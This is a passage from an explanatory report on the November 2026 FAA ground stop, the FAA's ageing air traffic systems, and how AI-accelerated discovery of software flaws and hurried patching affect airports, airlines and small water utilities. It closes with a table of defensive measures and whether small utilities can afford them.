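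The FAA has paused installation of the new routers, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*, but it is unclear who will provide a permanent fix. L3Harris said it had asked the router manufacturer, which it did not name, for a software change, according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). The next day, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new routers, said nobody had asked it to update its software, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground* (2026). L3Harris may have meant Cisco, which made the older routers.

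### Replacing the FAA's old systems

Many of the FAA's systems are hard to protect because they are old. *Air Traffic Control* (2024), by the GAO, Congress's audit office, reports that the FAA had rated 51 of its 138 air traffic control systems (37%) unsustainable. According to CBS News' *Before air travel meltdown, federal transportation officials received years of questions and*, former transport inspector general Eric Soskin said one maker of replacement parts had been out of business for over a decade.

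NextGen, an earlier $15 billion air traffic overhaul that the FAA launched in 2003, had achieved only about 16% of its expected benefits by the end of 2024, according to *FAA ‘NextGen’ US air traffic reform effort faces lengthy delays, over budget* (Shepardson, 2025).

Congress provided $12.5 billion for a new overhaul in July 2025. The FAA plans to finish the first phase by December 2028, but AVweb's *Bedford* reports that the agency now expects it to cost $16 billion. By 1 September 2026, the FAA had replaced more than 64% of its copper network, but supply problems have delayed the completion of 612 radar replacements until September 2028, according to CAPA's *US FAA delays completion of RSR installations to Sep-2028* (2026). Bedford told Congress in December that the FAA was also behind schedule in building the secure digital network that will replace the one that failed in November.

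GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) found that the FAA had neither a reliable cost estimate nor an integrated schedule. According to AVweb's *GAO*, the agency was managing 11,389 separate project schedules, so several teams could plan work at the same facility without coordinating to limit the effect on flights. The Transportation Department partly agreed with GAO's recommendations in September. In December, Duffy disputed the findings but promised senators the cost estimate and schedule within the week, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*.

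Duffy has requested another $50 billion in a two-page document that splits the money into five areas of roughly $10 billion each. Lawmakers from both parties have asked for more detail. Money alone wouldn't fix the coordination problem, and running more projects at once could make it worse. The department's inspector general warned in September that rushing upgrades could cause disruptions, according to CBS News.

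The FAA also depends heavily on one contractor, L3Harris. A 2024 audit found that the agency had improperly authorised 10 extensions of the company's network contract. Duffy says he is "stuck with" the company until a new system exists.

Newer systems should be easier to monitor and repair. But the FAA wants its control facilities to share a software platform, and a flaw or bad update in it could affect all of them at once. The agency has also begun using SMART, an AI-supported program, to predict congestion. People still make the decisions, so a wrong forecast should cause delays rather than put aircraft too close together.

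### Rules for airlines, airports and utilities

American airports and airlines get many of their cybersecurity rules from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). Since 2023 it has required many of them to separate networks, control access, monitor for intrusions and install security updates. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, says that in 2024 Congress gave the FAA exclusive power to make rules on aviation cybersecurity. FDD also argues that an intruder who exploited the gaps described in an April 2026 audit could cause at least as much disruption as the ground stop of January 2023. The warning is reasonable, but the audit's findings don't show that an attacker could get through all the remaining defences.

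The division of responsibility is confusing. GAO has called for more clarity about the TSA's role, and found that seven parts of the FAA carry out its cybersecurity strategy. In each year from 2024 to 2026, the FAA did not fully report its cybersecurity work and costs to the White House budget office, so it is hard to tell whether it spends enough.

Small water systems face fewer requirements. A 2018 law requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their electronic systems, but Braham has only about 1,700 residents. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, then withdrew the instruction after several states sued.

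In the European Union, the NIS2 directive covers most larger airlines, airports, air traffic services and utilities. These organisations must manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a serious incident. Separate aviation rules, called Part-IS, deal with information security risks that could affect flight safety. They have applied to airlines and air traffic services since February 2026.

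In June 2026, Olivier Jankovec, head of the airport trade group ACI Europe, said the group expected airports' suppliers to prepare for "Mythos-class threats" without delay. Passenger Terminal Today's *ACI Europe DG warns of new AI risks to aviation* lists his requests, which include exposing fewer systems to attack, tightening access and preparing to recover from attacks. He also asked suppliers to use similarly powerful AI tools, where possible, to search new and existing products for hidden flaws.

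The request isn't legally binding, but airports could write it into their contracts. Its most useful part may be the search of existing products, because airports keep equipment for many years. But a small supplier might not have access to the best models, or enough engineers to fix the problems those models find.

### Finding flaws faster than operators can fix them

AI has sped up finding software flaws much more than fixing them. Rob Joyce, a former White House cyber adviser, warned of this in 2025, telling a Google conference that "we suck at patching", Cybersecurity Dive reports. In November 2026 Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech*. Microsoft has been prioritizing the flaws it considers most dangerous, according to ProPublica.

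Getting a fix onto old industrial equipment can take months. The manufacturer has to write the fix and check it on each model. The operator then tests it on spare equipment, if it has any, and waits for a planned shutdown. A plant that shuts down twice a year may have to wait six months. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to work out what the fix changed, so publishing it can increase the danger to anyone who can't install it quickly.

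Simonovich describes the mismatch as "minutes to exploit, months to recover". This is a little unfair because it compares one quick step of an attack with the victim's whole recovery. His company also sells industrial security. But he is right that operators can't upgrade everything at once. He expects many manufacturers to stop supporting older products, leaving operators to protect them with firewalls and lists of approved programs.

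Operators can also decide which flaws to fix first. The Straits Times reports that about 100,000 flaws became public in 2026 and that attackers had exploited 1,363 of them, about 1.4%. A utility that deals with those first can leave most of the others until its next shutdown. But a flaw joins that group only after attackers have used it against someone, and AI could raise the percentage by making flaws easier to exploit.

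The US government has created a clearinghouse called Golden Eagle for sharing information about flaws that AI finds, according to Insurance Journal (2026). But Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that CISA has lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, and that the administration has proposed cutting the agency's programmes by $700 million. A list of flaws is less useful to a small utility if fewer people are available to explain what to do about them.

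### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 that new AI capabilities could shift the advantage to attackers. Defenders have to find and fix many flaws, while an attacker may need only one that works. Defenders, unlike attackers, also have to keep their equipment running while they try something new. Google (2026) told Congress that it had discovered a criminal using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw.

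Defenders have advantages too. They have the source code and the manuals, and AI developers have given some of them early access to the most capable models. When a software company fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update benefits, whereas an attacker has to break into each victim separately. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Reuters that AI was a more "valuable friend" to defenders than to attackers, and that it helps companies find ten times as many flaws.

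The number of flaws found doesn't settle the argument, because a flaw that nobody fixes may help attackers more than defenders. The number of attacks is more relevant. The insurance broker Marsh said its clients reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026). The increase is worrying, but it may be due to chance because both periods are short, and Marsh's figures don't show how many of the incidents involved AI.

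AI's effect on security probably depends on the organisation. A company that writes its own software and can update it within hours may well become safer. A waterworks with 20-year-old controllers gets little benefit from finding flaws faster, and attackers can use AI to read the same manuals. Airlines and airports are in between, with modern office computers alongside old or specialised systems.

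Defenders' early access to the best models also loses value over time. In late June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence agencies warned that the window for fixing flaws before adversaries had similar tools would start closing within months, according to ProPublica. Robert Lee of Dragos was more pessimistic, saying that infrastructure could be defended and defenders could win, but that he didn't think they would, according to Adevărul.

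### Whether hurried patching caused the recent outages

Some officials think the rush to fix flaws contributed to the outages of November 2026. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* relays a Financial Times report that lists the FAA among the affected organisations. The Washington Sun, citing three unnamed sources, also reported that the NSA and Wall Street executives had told members of Congress that fixes for flaws found by AI had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. Reuters couldn't verify the Sun's report.

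The explanations for individual outages support the claim in only one case.

| Disruption | Explanation | Link to flaws found by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email | An earlier upgrade of network capacity | Microsoft denied any link to AI |
| Air traffic control | A router installation during a change from copper to fibre | None found |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in its own hardware | None stated |
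| Apple online services | An internal update | None stated |
| NSA internal network | Routine maintenance, according to the NSA | The Director of National Intelligence blamed patches for a flaw that AI had helped find |

The case for including air traffic control is especially weak. WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages* reports that Senator Mark Warner, one of the most prominent supporters of the patching explanation, instead attributed the ground stop to physical upgrades of the FAA's fibre lines. That fits the accounts of the FAA and L3Harris. Warner's general statement on the outages was preliminary and didn't name any affected systems, according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far*.

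Hurried patching could cause the next outage, because emergency fixes often change basic parts of a system without full testing. Ari Schwartz, a former White House cybersecurity official, thinks hurried patching contributed to some of the recent outages, according to FOX 5 DC's *Top security officials face tough questions over widespread tech outages as Thanksgiving*.

Companies can reduce the danger of faulty updates by sending each update to a small group of computers first, as Federal News Network's *Effective EDR* (2024) recommends. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers. If 1% of them had received it two hours before the rest, and someone had noticed the failures and stopped the release, only about 85,000 would have crashed. Delaying a security update by two hours is usually a small risk, and much less dangerous than waiting six months because an earlier update went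 wrong.

### What small utilities can afford

The ratings in the table are rough judgements about a small utility without its own security staff.

| Measure | Human attacker | AI agent | Installation error | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking controllers off the internet | Strong | Strong | None | Yes |
| Separating office systems from OT | Strong | Strong, if no forgotten links remain | Limits the spread | Often needs outside help |
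| Limiting privileges | Moderate | Moderate | Can prevent some risky changes | Yes |
| Round-the-clock monitoring | Moderate | Moderate, with less time to respond | Strong | Rarely |
| Testing and staged installation | Weak | Weak | Strong | Partly, as spare equipment is expensive |
| Offline backups | Strong | Strong | Strong | Yes |
| Manual operation | Strong | Strong | Strong | Yes, if enough staff know how |
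| Independent backup systems | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Rarely |

Offline backups and manual operation are particularly good value because they help no matter what caused the failure. They reduce an extortionist's bargaining power and can shorten a long outage, but they don't prevent break-ins or undo harm that has already reached people, such as from badly treated water.

Round-the-clock monitoring is the hardest safeguard for a small utility to provide. Covering all 168 hours of a week takes at least five full-time staff, which in Braham would be one for every 340 residents. Several towns could share a monitoring service, or a state could pay for one. Sharing warnings is cheaper, but CSIS reports that funding cuts have led some of the centres that distribute threat information to charge membership fees.
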